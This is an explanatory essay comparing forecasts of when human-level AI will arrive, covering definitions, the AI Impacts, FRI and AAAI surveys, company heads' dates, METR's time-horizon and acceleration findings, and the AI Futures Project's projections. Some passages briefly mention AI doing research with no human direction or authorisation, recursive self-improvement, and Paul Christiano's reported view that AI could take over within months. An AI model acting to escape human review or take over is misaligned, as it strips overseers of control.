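# Expert disagreement about whether human-level AI is near, and how to weigh researchers without a financial stake

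## What is being predicted, and by whom

Human-level AI is a general term for artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Executives, researchers and forecasters have for years predicted widely different dates for its arrival. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told WSJ Magazine that it could arrive within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It questioned 1,580 of them in December 2024, and their combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2042. The results came out in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

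The two forecasts are thirteen or fourteen years apart. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the researchers answered almost two years before Hassabis spoke, and as late as December 2025 Hassabis himself was saying five to ten years. He also meant something different from what AI Impacts asked about, and he attached no probability to his date. So it helps to know what each side was forecasting before asking who is right.

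### What counts as human-level AI

Companies and forecasters usually talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they have no agreed definition of it. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts instead asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to assume that science continues without major disruption, leave aside jobs where being human is itself a qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and think about "feasibility, not adoption". This is a very high bar. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, so a machine that writes flawless contracts but cannot fit a boiler would not qualify.

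AI Impacts has a second measure, full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could take over every occupation. In the December 2024 survey its 50% year was 2098, 56 years after the one for HLMI. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be capable of every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the survey's own team is unsure why the dates are so far apart. The time needed to deploy the machines is probably not the explanation, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by the RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment" on top of capability. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, refers to occupations "becoming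 fully automatable", which is about what machines could do, whether or not anyone has yet put them to work.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, drops physical work altogether. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

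- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times what the equivalent human labour would cost.

Panelists predict the year when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert's answer, 2050, is therefore a prediction of when this majority will form. A footnote to the same post makes the definition less clear by describing AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

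The companies' definitions are shorter and looser. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't require them to outperform humans at all such work, and it sets no condition on cost. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Few office workers could do that, so the test is more demanding than OpenAI's definition in that respect, but it doesn't cover physical work such as plumbing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes AI "broadly better than almost all humans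 at almost all things", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

The Forecasting Research Institute also counts a system as AGI only if customers can buy it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that his company may have an AGI-level system internally by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* in the Ukrainian weekly ZN.UA. If he is right and OpenAI keeps the system to itself, the institute's panelists could correctly answer that AGI does not yet exist.

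A hypothetical forecaster, with invented dates, shows how much a forecast depends on the definition of human-level AI. She thinks that by 2030 AI will do most desk work somewhat better than an ordinary professional, but no physical work. By 2035 she expects it to beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk occupation, at a reasonable price. She expects it to produce theories as important as Einstein's by 2040, and robots to match human dexterity by 2050. Her answers to each questioner would be as follows.

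| Definition | Does the desk-only system of 2030 count? | Her date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if desk work makes up most economically valuable work | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | No, it does not yet beat the top tenth in every desk occupation | 2035, or whenever most panelists agree |
| Hassabis | No, it lacks some human cognitive abilities | 2040 |
| HLMI | No, physical tasks count | 2050 |
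| Full automation of labour | No, physical occupations count | 2050 |

Her dates span twenty years, although her views have not changed. Even the date in the first row depends on how she measures valuable work. Desk work may well be most of it if she counts by wages in a rich country, but probably isn't if she counts by the number of people employed worldwide, in which case her date moves from 2030 towards 2050.

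Some researchers think that AGI, loosely defined, already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian site Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI exists now. The poll was small, and answers tend to vary when a definition leaves so much to individual judgment, so the percentage deserves little weight. Still, it would be very odd for a fifth of any group of researchers to say that machines already meet a stricter definition, such as doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

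Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that substantial disagreement remains when people share a definition and have the same information. Colleagues in one organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Timelines and median years

A timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The useful ones give probabilities across many years. For example, *My AI Opinions*, a post on the widely read independent blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The median year is 2034, the year by which the blogger thinks arrival is as likely as not. Quoting only that year leaves out that the blogger puts a quarter of the probability before the end of 2027 and another quarter after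 2045.

The blogger also distinguishes between what AI can do and what it is used for. He estimates a 25% chance that it will take under three years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take under ten. Two people may therefore hold the same view even if one predicts 2034 for the capability and the other predicts 2044 for its use in the workplace.

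A late median leaves more room for an early arrival than most readers suppose. Take the 2042 figure, which lay 18 years ahead when the researchers answered. The simplest spread with that median is one in which each year carries the same chance of being the year, provided HLMI has not come before. The probability that it still hasn't come then halves every 18 years. By the end of 2030, six years in, that probability is

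0.5^(6/18) ≈ 0.79

so the chance that HLMI has arrived is about 21%. Nobody has to believe that real progress follows so simple a rule, but it can be checked against one real answer. In the 2023 survey the median year was 2047, 24 years off, and the same arithmetic gives 1 − 0.5^(4/24), or about 11%, by 2027. Sandkühler and colleagues report that the researchers' combined forecast for 2027 was in fact 10%. One matching point says little about the rest of the curve. It does show that a group with a median year in the late 2040s gave a one-in-ten chance to a date only four years away, and that quoting "2042" as proof that researchers rule out 2030 is a misreading.

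A group forecast also depends on how the individual answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's probabilities, averages the curves, and reports the year at which the average reaches 50%. A result of 2042 therefore does not mean that half of the researchers expect HLMI by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median expert's answer. The two methods can produce different years from the same opinions. Whichever method is used, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range rather than a median year. Its example, which combines the 2023 answers on tasks and on occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the respondents' uncertainty much better than the single year 2047 does.

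Company heads rarely give a range of dates with probabilities. In early 2025, Altman said AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, according to Gizmodo. "Probably" means more than even odds, so his median year is 2029 at the latest. Hassabis said "It's soon", which is consistent with almost any distribution that puts a good deal of weight on the next few years. Many of the surveyed researchers already agree with him if he means that AGI by 2028 is a realistic possibility, but if he means that it is more likely than not, most of the apparent disagreement is real.

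### Who the forecasters are

The best-known dates come from company heads, meaning the chief executives and founders of firms that build AI: Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, and Elon Musk of xAI. They are not unanimous. Elsewhere in the industry, Marc Benioff of the software firm Salesforce likened the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo. Company staff, meaning employees of the firms that build the most capable models, see unreleased systems before anyone else, and the public mostly hears from those who choose to speak.

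AI Impacts defined the group of published researchers by how it sampled them. For each of its two latest surveys, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. A professor and a Google engineer qualify on the same terms, so the surveys don't represent only academics. AI Impacts suspects that its latest sample contains too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

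Independent researchers and commentators work at non-profits, at universities or for themselves, and are not paid by a company that builds frontier models. "Independent" here refers only to who pays them, not to what they believe. The Astral Codex Ten blogger's median year of 2034, for example, is far closer to the company heads' dates than to the published researchers' date for full automation.

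Superforecasters usually know less about AI than any of these people. Organisers of forecasting tournaments choose them for their accuracy on earlier questions, typically about politics and economics, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as "skilled generalist forecasters". The case for listening to them is that forecasting may be a separate skill that people don't necessarily learn from years of building neural networks.

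These groups overlap, and "expert" in a headline can mean several of them at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Its median year and that of AI Impacts' published researchers come from different kinds of people using different definitions, so a gap between the two may not reflect different judgements about AI.

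### What counts as a financial stake

A financial stake is money that a person stands to gain or lose depending on what others believe about AI's progress. Shares are the obvious example, but salary also counts, because a laboratory that loses investors' confidence will stop hiring. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invited viewers of a filmed interview to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by the Czech site SMARTmania.

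Grants and fees can also create a financial stake, so people who have never worked for an AI company may have one. A non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI may receive more donations when the danger looks close. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, responds to this suspicion in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. A reader can discount her own account somewhat, but the objection and the reply both address the relevant question of whether funding gives her a reason to favor particular results. The payment of about $50 that respondents receive for completing her survey is not a stake, because they get it whatever they answer and it doesn't grow if others come to believe them.

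Dividing researchers into industry and academia does not reliably separate those with a financial stake in AI from those without one. A professor of computer science could, for example, publish at NeurIPS, draw a university salary and own a tenth of a start-up that sells AI agents to hospitals. AI Impacts would count her among its published researchers and a newspaper would call her an academic. Yet her shares might be worth several times her pension, and their price would move with what investors believe about AI. Talk of human-level AI in three years might raise that price by drawing money to her firm, or lower it by persuading investors that a general model from a much larger company will soon make her product obsolete.

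Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, warning that both companies were racing to build systems that they could neither fully control nor understand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). By resigning, he gave up the salary that tied him to Anthropic's fortunes. Whether a former employee still gains when investors believe in the company depends on whether they kept their shares. Coxon still says that the systems these companies are building "will soon be superhuman".

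## The view that human-level AI is a few years away

Most people who expect human-level AI by about 2030 give a similar account of how it will arrive. AI models already write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, and the jobs they can finish alone keep getting longer. These forecasters expect that models will soon be able to do all the research needed to build a better model, including choosing what to try next. They expect better models to then do better research and quickly gain the abilities still missing. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry".

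Because of this story, many of the short forecasts give a date for AI that can do AI research, not for human-level AI itself. Most of these forecasters expect human-level AI to follow within months, but it could take longer. A system could be superb at training neural networks and remain a mediocre negotiator for years if negotiation turns out to need data that nobody has collected.

### What the company heads forecast

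Hassabis changed his forecast for AGI twice in 2026. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, compared the first two forecasts in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. At Davos in January, Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. At Stanford in the spring, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". By October he was saying 2028 or 2029, so the middle of his range had moved about five years earlier in nine months.

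Part of that change may come from a different definition of AGI. In January his definition included "physical intelligence", the kind of bodily control that athletes have, as well as the full range of cognitive abilities. Press reports of his October remarks mention only the cognitive part. In January he said robotics was still a long way off, so leaving it out would bring the date forward even if he had learned nothing new. He has probably changed his mind as well, since the Stanford forecast came only months after the Davos one. Marcus shares the January definition, thinks the January date is the more sensible of the two, and doesn't expect AGI this decade.

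Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Anthropic predicted that it would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this prediction in detail. Its author, who works on AI safety outside the companies, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it were more precise and thinks it unlikely to come true.

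OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That date is a target, which isn't quite the same as a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the only one of the group to give probabilities. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

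| Who | Date | What would have to exist | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | End of 2026, inside OpenAI | An AGI-level system | None; he says it "may" happen |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Early 2027 | "Powerful AI" | None |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | None; it is a target |
| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | None |
| Clark | End of 2028 | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 60% |

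Clark's numbers leave a 40% chance that this doesn't happen by the end of 2028, which others tend to omit when they summarise him. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites him and OpenAI for the statement that the companies "expect to reach this milestone between 2027 and 2028". The milestone is AI research with no human direction, review or authorisation. Neither source is that firm, and OpenAI's target is compatible with people continuing to approve the big decisions.

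The heads of the companies also disagree with one another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told his staff in July 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Meta builds such agents, so he is likely to be well informed about their progress.

### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known evidence for a short timeline comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the best models in early 2025 nearly always completed tasks that take a person under four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds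 half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. Task length is measured by how long a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

The curve is a logistic one. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for a task, it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t = h* the chance is one half. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two points put *k* at just under 0.6. The same curve then gives the model about a 63% chance on a two-hour task, and a 95% chance only on tasks of about two minutes. An employer who needs work to be right nineteen times in twenty would find that much less impressive than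 five hours. An employer who can check the work cheaply and run it again might not care.

The argument for a short timeline rests on how fast the horizon grows. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Pistillo and colleagues cite later estimates of roughly four months. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, it would take 3.4 doublings to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and seven to reach a year (about 2,000 hours).

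| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

So even the slower, older trend reaches year-long projects by about 2030, and the faster one reaches them around the time OpenAI wants to have its automated researcher. If a model can do a year of a skilled engineer's work without help, it is natural to think it can do most of what the engineer does.

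The Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that readers had wrongly taken METR's original study as confirmation of AGI within five years. It said the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since steepened, which weakens the case against those forecasts, but the broader point still stands because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to human-level AI. Even people with short timelines concede this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its model on METR's horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in August that the method "has huge weaknesses". They were trying to forecast when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human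 software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They couldn't say what horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The 50% horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On software tasks that are easy to check, it now seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, whose author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model with a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks might therefore manage about 320 hours on the first kind of work and between five and eight hours on the second. The second kind seems closer to most jobs, since most jobs have no automatic test of whether the work is good.

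The newest values are also the least reliable. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, because a model that succeeds at nearly all of them gives little information about where it would start to fail. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The problem will get harder to fix. Joel Becker of METR said in a talk summarised by AI Engineer that if horizons keep doubling, there may not be time between rounds of tests to build and check tasks that are long enough.

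Becker argues that the lines on these charts have stayed straight through large changes in scale, so extending them is a reasonable default until something changes the trend. Scarcer chips or money could slow it, and a new architecture or AI-driven research could speed it up. The trend is therefore decent evidence that AI will do much longer software jobs in 2028 than in 2026, but weaker evidence about jobs whose results are hard to check.

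### AI that speeds up AI research

The companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic grades this work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at or above the level where AI does large chunks under close human direction. By November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues, who collect these figures, add that people still set the higher-level research directions and make the consequential decisions. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any category it measured.

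A share of the work is not a speed, though. The usual way to connect them is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest goes at the old pace, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes half of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then runs about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double its speed. If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, the project runs more than five times faster. The first improvements can therefore look disappointing while the last few have a large effect, which is why people who expect human-level AI soon care so much about how much of the work still depends on humans. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

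The law also helps explain why employees report far larger gains than their company achieves. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole firm. METR (2026) also advised caution in its May survey of AI use, because people with a fast tool take on extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, so their speed rises by more than the value of their work. In a review that same month, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about risk.

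Code output has the same difficulty. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to use the rise in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much faster its researchers had become. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One objection in the discussion of his post is that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

On 5 November 2026, METR published a better measure, based on the models that AI research produces. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 key staff. They found that the company's models gained on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times,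 and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build models.

This was new. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had claimed a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes METR's findings at length. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The doubling is clear only when the data include unreleased models.

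There are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, on which AI does unusually well, and METR says that it may exaggerate real improvement. The baseline period may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this finding. Compute is the most obvious potential bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company staffed by all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than AI companies make today. A lack of compute might limit large numbers of artificial researchers in the same way.

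The published researchers' median year for HLMI is 2042, 16 years after 2026. If they assumed the old pace of progress, and progress now ran steadily at twice that pace, those 16 years would become eight and the date would be 2034. Reaching HLMI by the end of 2028 would require about eight times the old pace from now on. This calculation is crude, since some respondents surely allowed for acceleration already, but it shows that the disagreement is largely about whether progress will accelerate well beyond one doubling. METR thinks there is a significant risk that it will, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction that it will.

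### What insiders can see

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models before outsiders do. According to The Indian Express, these include three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Staff also see which experiments worked, how the next training run is going and which tasks their colleagues no longer do by hand. If they expect human-level AI sooner than outsiders do, perhaps they know more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that it is hard for outsiders to get a strong sense of the pace because most research happens inside the leading companies.

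Until November this was difficult to test, because the people who had the information also held shares in the companies. METR's investigation came close to a test, since its researchers don't work for Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, but largely agreed with the insiders after seeing the data. They also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, so even a careful outsider who read everything the company published would have underestimated it.

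That is good evidence that inside information exists and that it points towards faster progress. But readers have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends it by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they leave outsiders unable to judge whether the hidden evidence is as strong as METR thinks.

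Inside information doesn't settle the date either, since Sarma and colleagues found disagreement among coworkers who had the same data. Zuckerberg and Hassabis both see unreleased models, yet one was complaining of slow agents in the same year that the other brought his date forward. Companies also tend to release their models, or something close to them, within months, so a well-informed outsider will mostly know by spring what an insider knew the previous July. A lead of half a year helps insiders judge whether progress is speeding up now, but it can't by itself justify a forecast more than a decade earlier than someone else's. Most of that difference has to come from beliefs about later progress, which insiders haven't seen either.

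### People outside the companies

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed case for a short timeline, and its members don't work for an AI company. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This second milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, so it is at least as demanding as most companies' definitions of AGI.

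It was a big change, since Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, and in August even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report, which gave a speed-up of 1.9 times. Taking 80% of the 0.9 above normal speed gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had put the probability of an acceleration that high by November below 4%.

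They then tried several ways of projecting forward.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | What might be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
| Extend staff's reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Leaves out further acceleration |
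| Extend the gain in research speed per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 | Depends on when the speed-up began |
| Keep only those runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The model had thought this speed-up very unlikely |

The dates agree well, but they aren't independent. Nearly all of them start from Anthropic's measurements of itself or METR's measurements at Anthropic, so an error there would shift them together. The estimate in the last row is the least reliable. If a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens within three months, the event may simply have been unlikely, or the model may be wrong about how AI progress works. Lifland and colleagues take the second possibility seriously and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusion. They also say they wrote the post quickly and may have made modelling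 mistakes, though probably none that would overturn the main result.

Many outlets reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of 2027, but these reports need careful reading. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described his group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, as built around 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. In the post the article quotes, Kokotajlo wrote "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and that they had since become a bit longer still, to around 2030. The article's description and Kokotajlo's statement can both be true, because the most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing.

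Other reports confused the milestones. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that AGI was now due in 2031. May 2031 was the group's modelled date for the automated coder, which only needs to be able to write software. Kokotajlo's own median for the automated coder was late 2029 at the time, and in April he brought it forward to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His forecasts got later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so anyone who quotes a year from him should also give the milestone and the month he made the forecast.

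Other outsiders moved in the same direction after METR's report, though not all as far. According to the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. Zvi doesn't work at Anthropic, but his forecast is very close to Clark's.

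Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, are often counted in this camp. In September 2026 both put their names to a paper called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, alongside Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The two academics evidently take this mechanism behind the short forecasts seriously, but that doesn't commit either of them to a year. Hinton wrote on Twitter in May 2023 that he expected AI to overtake people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence", and Bengio gave the same range that summer. Counted from 2023, that range runs from 2028 to 2043, which includes both Hassabis's latest date and the published researchers' median.

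## The view that it is decades away or needs new ideas

Many AI researchers have seen the same progress and don't expect it to lead to human-level AI soon. Some think today's methods lack an ability that people have, such as learning on the job, and that more data and computing power won't supply it. Others think capable AI may well come soon, but that its mistakes and people's caution and habits will keep it out of most work for decades.

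People who think human-level AI needs new ideas don't all expect it to be far off. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, sees serious gaps in what current models can do, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That is sooner than the published researchers' date of 2042. The argument about missing ideas is older than chatbots. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) lists published versions of it, and defines current methods as techniques that engineers already know and involve no "qualitatively new ideas".

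### The AAAI survey

The figure that sceptics cite most often comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies, put to its whole community. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025) includes the survey results and chapters on the state of the field by 24 experienced researchers. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, recruited the researchers, who wrote the chapters between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

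Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. Roughly a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, with about 20% each in Asia and Europe. Anyone in the community could take part, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

In the AAAI survey, 76% of those who answered the question doubted that scaling up current AI approaches would achieve AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this, not quite accurately, as 76% of all 475 respondents doubting that scaling up large language models (LLMs) would do so. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is not a share of all 475. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, for example, and 31% (about 150) chose robots and other embodied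 AI. The result is also more striking than the article suggests, because the question covered all the approaches then in use, not only LLMs.

The 76% figure from AAAI's survey reflects a judgement about method and gives no date. A respondent who expected the missing idea in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2070. Someone who thought scaling would work, but only after forty more years, would have been counted among the optimists. The 76% is therefore evidence for a late timeline only if we also assume something about how quickly researchers find new ideas, which AAAI's question did not cover.

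The word "current" also makes the answers hard to interpret. They date from before March 2025, and companies have since changed how they train and run their models, as well as how large they make them. If a later model reached AGI with the help of a program that manages its notes, some respondents would call that scaling with a bit of engineering, while others would count the notes as a new idea.

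Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. A quarter put the share at 75% or more. Since then, models built on neural networks have done very well at mathematics. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI. It is now hard to argue that such models can't reason at a human level in mathematics. It is less clear whether the majority was wrong about the techniques, because models can write and run programs while they work, and programs are symbolic.

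Some of the doubt in 2025 was about the systems then available more than the approach behind them. According to *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), most researchers regarded generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as the key parts of intelligence. They were generally reluctant to call systems based on LLMs intelligent, but less reluctant about "future systems based on a similar technology".

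### What long interviews add

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers to learn why they held their views and how firmly, which a survey form doesn't record. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and took the other five on recommendation. Gates approached them by cold email, offered money and didn't mention AI safety. Probably fewer than 5% of the people chosen at random replied, which Gates says favoured friendly people who had time or wanted the payment.

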